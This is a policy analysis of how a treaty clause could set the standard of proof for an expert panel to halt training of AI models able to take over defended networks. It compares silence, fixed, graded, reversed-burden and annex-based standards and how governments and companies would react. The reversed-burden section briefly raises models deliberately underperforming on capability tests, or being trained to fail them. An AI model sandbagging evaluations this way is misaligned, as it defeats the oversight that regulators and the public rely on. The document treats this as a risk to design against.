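Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state would lose 10 units from a missed trigger. Each would lose 2 units from a halt, in delayed products and research, whether or not the model had the ability. A halt is then worthwhile for a state if the probability that the model has the ability is above 2/10, or 20%. But a halt also makes the leader lose 5 more units as its rival catches up, while the follower gains 1.5.

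| Place in the race | Net cost of a halt | Halt worthwhile above | Wants a halt at 65%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 7 | 70% | No |
| Close follower | 0.5 | 5% | Yes |
| State without frontier developers | 2 | 20% | Yes |

A follower that valued catching up at more than 2 units would want a halt even if it knew the model was harmless. A leader that put the loss from a missed trigger at 5 instead of 10 would refuse a halt at any probability, because it would lose 7 from the halt. A government that considers the threat a hoax is probably in that position, so no standard of proof is likely to win it over. The predictions below about the leader assume a US government that has at least agreed to negotiate.

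The roles would be reversed if the clause froze every developer where it stood, because the leader would keep its lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal on those terms and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. An essay published by Lawfare explains that second place looks so dangerous because war against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered weapons "could mean annihilation". So a follower that resists a low standard may be objecting to the kind of halt it would trigger.

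States' interests also change when they do not know who will be ahead, but this makes early agreement easier only if neither side looks much more likely to lead. In the example, two rivals that each expect a 50% chance of leading would both face an average loss of 3.75 and accept a threshold of 37.5%. If both thought today's leader had an 80% chance of staying ahead, the leader would want a threshold of 57% and the follower 18%.

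The standard a party prefers also depends on whether it expects to accuse or be accused. The United States wanted nuclear test inspections to be easy to start but became more cautious about chemical inspections once its own sites were subject to them. A country leading in AI that suspected a rival of hiding a stronger model would have reason to want a low standard of proof for that rival.

The entries in the next table are all inferences about how strongly each party would resist each of the five options, assuming the leader's model reaches the panel first.

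| Option | Leading developer state | Close follower | States without frontier developers | Companies | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Strongly | Somewhat | Somewhat | Strongly | Little |
| One fixed standard, above 50% | Strongly | Little | Little | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Graded standards | Somewhat | Somewhat | Little | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Reversed burden | Strongly | Strongly | Somewhat | Strongly | Strongly |
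| Amendable annex | Strongly | Somewhat | Little | Somewhat | Little |

### Silence

The first option keeps the running example and makes the delegation to the panel explicit:

> Each party shall halt the training of stronger models once the expert panel finds that an existing model can take over a defended company network without human help. The panel shall decide how to weigh the evidence.

With the panel's estimate at 65%, nobody can predict the result. The main weakness is that the members would choose their standard while looking at a particular country's model. The best repair is to make them choose earlier:

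> The panel shall publish its standard of proof before it examines any model. A change to the standard shall apply only to models that the panel has not begun to examine.

If the panel published a threshold of "above 50%", its estimate of 65% would lead to a halt, just as it would if the treaty itself set that threshold. But the parties would still be trusting the panel not to choose 10% or 90% for the next model.

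The US government has not published its framework, which suggests that it accepts undisclosed criteria when American officials apply them. Judging by Trump's speech at the UN, it would probably object to giving a foreign panel the same freedom. This is an inference, and a US government that expected to control several appointments might prefer a clause with no stated standard to one with an unfavourable number. A follower would worry that a panel under American influence would require less proof against the follower's models than against American ones.

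Companies have given better evidence of their view. On 6 August Fortune (2026) reported that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were unsure whether they could submit their models to the American review or what that would involve. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asked Trump to publish the framework. These reports and the Paris signatories' wish for predictability suggest that many companies would oppose an unwritten standard, especially smaller ones, because they have fewer contacts in government.

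States without frontier developers left the same question open in their September call, so they might accept a clause that states no standard if that secured an agreement. But they would probably have little influence over the panel, so they also have a reason to want its standard in writing. The panel would probably welcome the freedom to choose a standard, although its members would also take the blame for their choice.

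### One fixed standard

A fixed standard needs only one more sentence:

> The panel shall make this finding if it considers the probability to be above 50%.

An estimate of 65% triggers a halt because it is above the 50% threshold. However, the word "it" in the clause treats the panel as having a single estimate, when each of the nine members will have their own. Suppose they put the probability at 30%, 40%, 45%, 48%, 49%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 90%. The average is about 62%, which requires a halt. But the median is 49%, and only four of the nine members are above 50%, so a majority vote would let training continue. Supporters and opponents of a halt could each claim that the panel had found in their favour.

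The repair is to specify how to combine the estimates:

> Each member shall publish an estimate with reasons. The panel shall make this finding if the median estimate is above 50%.

The median is better than the average because it is harder to manipulate. A member who believed 80% could raise the average by reporting 100%, but the median would stay at 49%. On a nine-member panel, the median also gives the same result as a simple majority vote in which every member applies the 50% standard.

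The leader would probably accept a fixed number only if it was high. With a threshold of 75%, the panel's 65% finding would not stop American training, so the US government could present the clause at home as a safeguard against false alarms. The follower has reason to prefer a low number while it is behind, but it might also ask for 75% if it expected to take the lead before the panel's first finding. Both predictions are inferred from the parties' positions in the race, since neither government has proposed a number.

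States without frontier developers have the most to gain from a numerical standard, because they don't need a laboratory of their own to check whether the panel applied it. That fits the Paris Declaration's emphasis on predictability, though several of its signatories might object once they saw a specific figure. States without developers could also change their position if they built a frontier model and faced the panel as developers themselves. iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site, reports that President Macron of France wants countries to pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model, so that none of them becomes a "vassal" of a great power.

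*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. This suggests that they would accept a written standard more readily than Huang would, provided it also bound their competitors, though not necessarily a standard of 50%. Panel members might also resist, since a published estimate would affect their reputations for years, whether or not the model turned out to be harmless.

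### Graded standards

A single number cannot distinguish a short pause from a long halt. Graded standards could begin with the meeting that the September call proposed:

> The parties shall meet within seven days if the panel puts the probability above 20%. They shall pause the training of stronger models for 90 days if the probability is above 40%, and halt that training for as long as it is above 75%. The panel shall find that a party has broken this treaty only if it is more than 90% sure.

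When the panel's estimate reaches 65%, the parties meet and pause training for 90 days, long enough to test the model against live defenders. Suppose a model with the ability would win the trial 90% of the time, and one without it would win 20% of the time because the defenders made mistakes. A win raises the panel's estimate to about 89%, and the long halt begins. A loss lowers it to about 19%, and training resumes. The best argument for acting on weak evidence at first is that either result is enough to decide whether to begin the long halt.

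The main weakness is that a developer could refuse access and wait. On day 91 the estimate would still be 65%, too low for a long halt. The treaty could stop the clock:

> The 90 days shall not run while a developer withholds access that the panel has requested. The panel may renew the pause once, if it needs more time to complete a test.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests what access could include, such as letting inspectors question employees and examine hardware in person. The drawback of allowing only one renewal is that if the developer cooperates and the estimate is still 65% after both pauses, training resumes even though the model is more likely than not to have the ability.

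Wagman (2026) proposes something similar in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Governments would agree in advance on early warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the research AI does on its own, and on steps to slow down before a model reached the dangerous capability. Wagman argues that neither rival has reason to hold back unless it is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also wants the two countries to create time for safety work.

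The leader might resist this option less than the others. The American review already envisages up to 30 days of government access before a release, which suggests some tolerance for short delays. But the review is voluntary and domestic, and it delays a release rather than training. A 90-day pause would also erase a three-month lead if the follower could keep training until it caught up, so the US government would probably demand a shorter pause or one that stopped everyone.

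If the follower got the second, it would have more reason to resist, since a long halt could leave it behind indefinitely. It might still accept the first pause if both sides' laboratories were open to inspection.

Companies would probably fight over what they could do during the pause. Fortune reports that under the American framework, a developer's own employees would have limited access to a model while the government reviewed it. Developers that use their best models for research would lose more from such a rule than from a delayed release. OpenAI has written that governments need to see how frontier capabilities are developing before they can judge whether new safeguards or international coordination are warranted. This suggests that OpenAI would accept a pause for gathering evidence more readily than a long halt.

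States without frontier developers would probably support graded standards because the lowest step is their own proposal, but campaigners might not. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants an immediate halt to work on AI systems that improve themselves, so he would probably consider a meeting and a 90-day pause too weak. The panel could be accused of bias at each of the four thresholds. Its members could be tempted to report 70% instead of 80% because a pause is easier to defend than a long halt.

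### A reversed burden

The fourth option is a rule-out standard, with training halted from the start:

> No party shall train a model stronger than those in use when this treaty enters into force until the panel is more than 90% sure that no existing model can take over a defended company network without human help.

The halt continues at 65%, as it would at 15%. After the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two OpenAI models in December 2026, training would probably stop the day the treaty took effect and not resume, because the panel could hardly become 90% sure that those models lacked the ability.

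Longer lists of capabilities make the burden much heavier. Suppose the treaty named ten, and the panel was 95% sure that a model lacked each one. The model would pass ten separate tests, each with a 90% threshold. But if the capabilities were independent, the panel could be only about 60% sure that the model lacked all ten (0.95^10), and the model would fail a single 90% test covering the whole list.

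The main weakness is thus that a conditional halt can become a permanent ban without anybody having chosen one. The best repair is to let developers know in advance what evidence will be enough:

> The panel shall publish a set of tests for each capability. It shall treat the capability as absent if existing models fail all of them, unless it has evidence that a model underperformed on purpose. It shall give its decision within 60 days.

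The panel should publish only tests that would reveal the ability at least 90% of the time. It would also have to replace the tests often, or developers could train models to fail them. These changes would make no difference for the two OpenAI models, because any fair set of tests would cover what they have already done.

This option would almost certainly meet the most resistance. Trump told the UN that he would not "stifle growth", and a ban that began without a finding of danger would do that more directly than any other version of the clause, so American resistance is a fairly safe inference. Chinese resistance is less certain. The ban would keep a trailing country behind the leader unless it allowed training up to the level of the strongest existing model. This version does allow that, which would reduce China's objection and increase America's.

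Most companies would probably also resist, including some that support a slowdown. Amodei, for example, opposes a general pause. As Wagman notes, scepticism about the leading companies' motives is reasonable. A burden of proof that a rich developer can afford to meet might keep smaller ones out. Developers of open-weight models could hardly persuade a panel to accept safeguards as a reason to let training continue, because users can remove them, as the Paris signatories acknowledged.

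Support would come mainly from campaigners. Aguirre calls for licences that require companies to guarantee, before they develop a system, that it will be controllable and safe. States without frontier developers have been more cautious. They asked for compulsory tests before deployment rather than a ban on training until safety was proved, and they wanted to avoid "widening the gap between countries" in access to the benefits. Some would therefore probably fear losing useful products.

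The panel would have its own reasons to object. Under the other options, its members are blamed for stopping training or for failing to stop it. Under this one, they would sign every approval, and if an approved model later attacked a power grid, they would have certified that it couldn't. Refusing approval would be safer for them, which would make the ban even harder to end.

### A standard in an amendable annex

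The fifth option moves the details out of the main text:

> The panel shall apply the standard of proof and the voting rule in Annex A. The parties may amend Annex A by a three-quarters majority.

If Annex A requires a probability above 50% and a simple majority of the panel, an estimate of 65% leads to a halt. But the parties could change the annex after learning of the estimate. In a treaty with 40 members, 30 votes would be enough to raise the standard to 75% and save the leader's model, or to lower it to 1% and stop all training. The parties could also keep the standard but require seven of the panel's nine votes instead of five.

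The main text can limit both kinds of change:

> Annex A may not set the standard below 40% or above 60%, or require more than a simple majority of the panel. An amendment shall take effect after six months and shall not apply to models that the panel has begun to examine.

An estimate of 65% now triggers a halt under any standard the annex may contain. The parties can still adjust the number as they learn how much harm each kind of error does. Six months is a long wait in AI development, so the main text would need to let the panel respond to new kinds of test without an amendment.

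The United States, as the leader in AI, would probably resist any annex that other parties could amend against its vote. It came to believe that WTO judges had taken away a concession it had bargained for, and such an annex would let the other parties do so openly. A president would also have to explain to the Senate why foreign governments could later change the evidence needed to stop American training. These are inferences, but they fit the administration's emphasis on sovereignty.

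China might be more comfortable with the form. Its domestic rules already combine compulsory testing with technical standards that change often, which weakly suggests that it would not object to an annex as such. It would probably object to the voting rule if the United States and its allies could assemble three-quarters of the votes, since it also feared being outvoted on nuclear inspections.

The annex gives states without frontier developers influence they lack elsewhere, because their votes would count as much as the leading state's. The Paris signatories want technical standards that "keep pace" with advances in frontier models, and an annex is easier to update than a treaty that every parliament must ratify again. Companies seem to want to write those standards themselves, since they agreed in the White House accord to meet regularly and develop best practices. They would probably resist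 an annex written by diplomats but could support one that gave their engineers a formal role. The panel would probably welcome the annex if it could propose amendments and nobody could change the rules during a case.

Negotiators could offer both the United States and China a veto over amendments, which would be a much safer concession than a veto over the panel's findings or appointments. A government that blocked an amendment would only keep the existing standard in force. If that standard was "above 50%", a finding of 65% would still trigger the halt.
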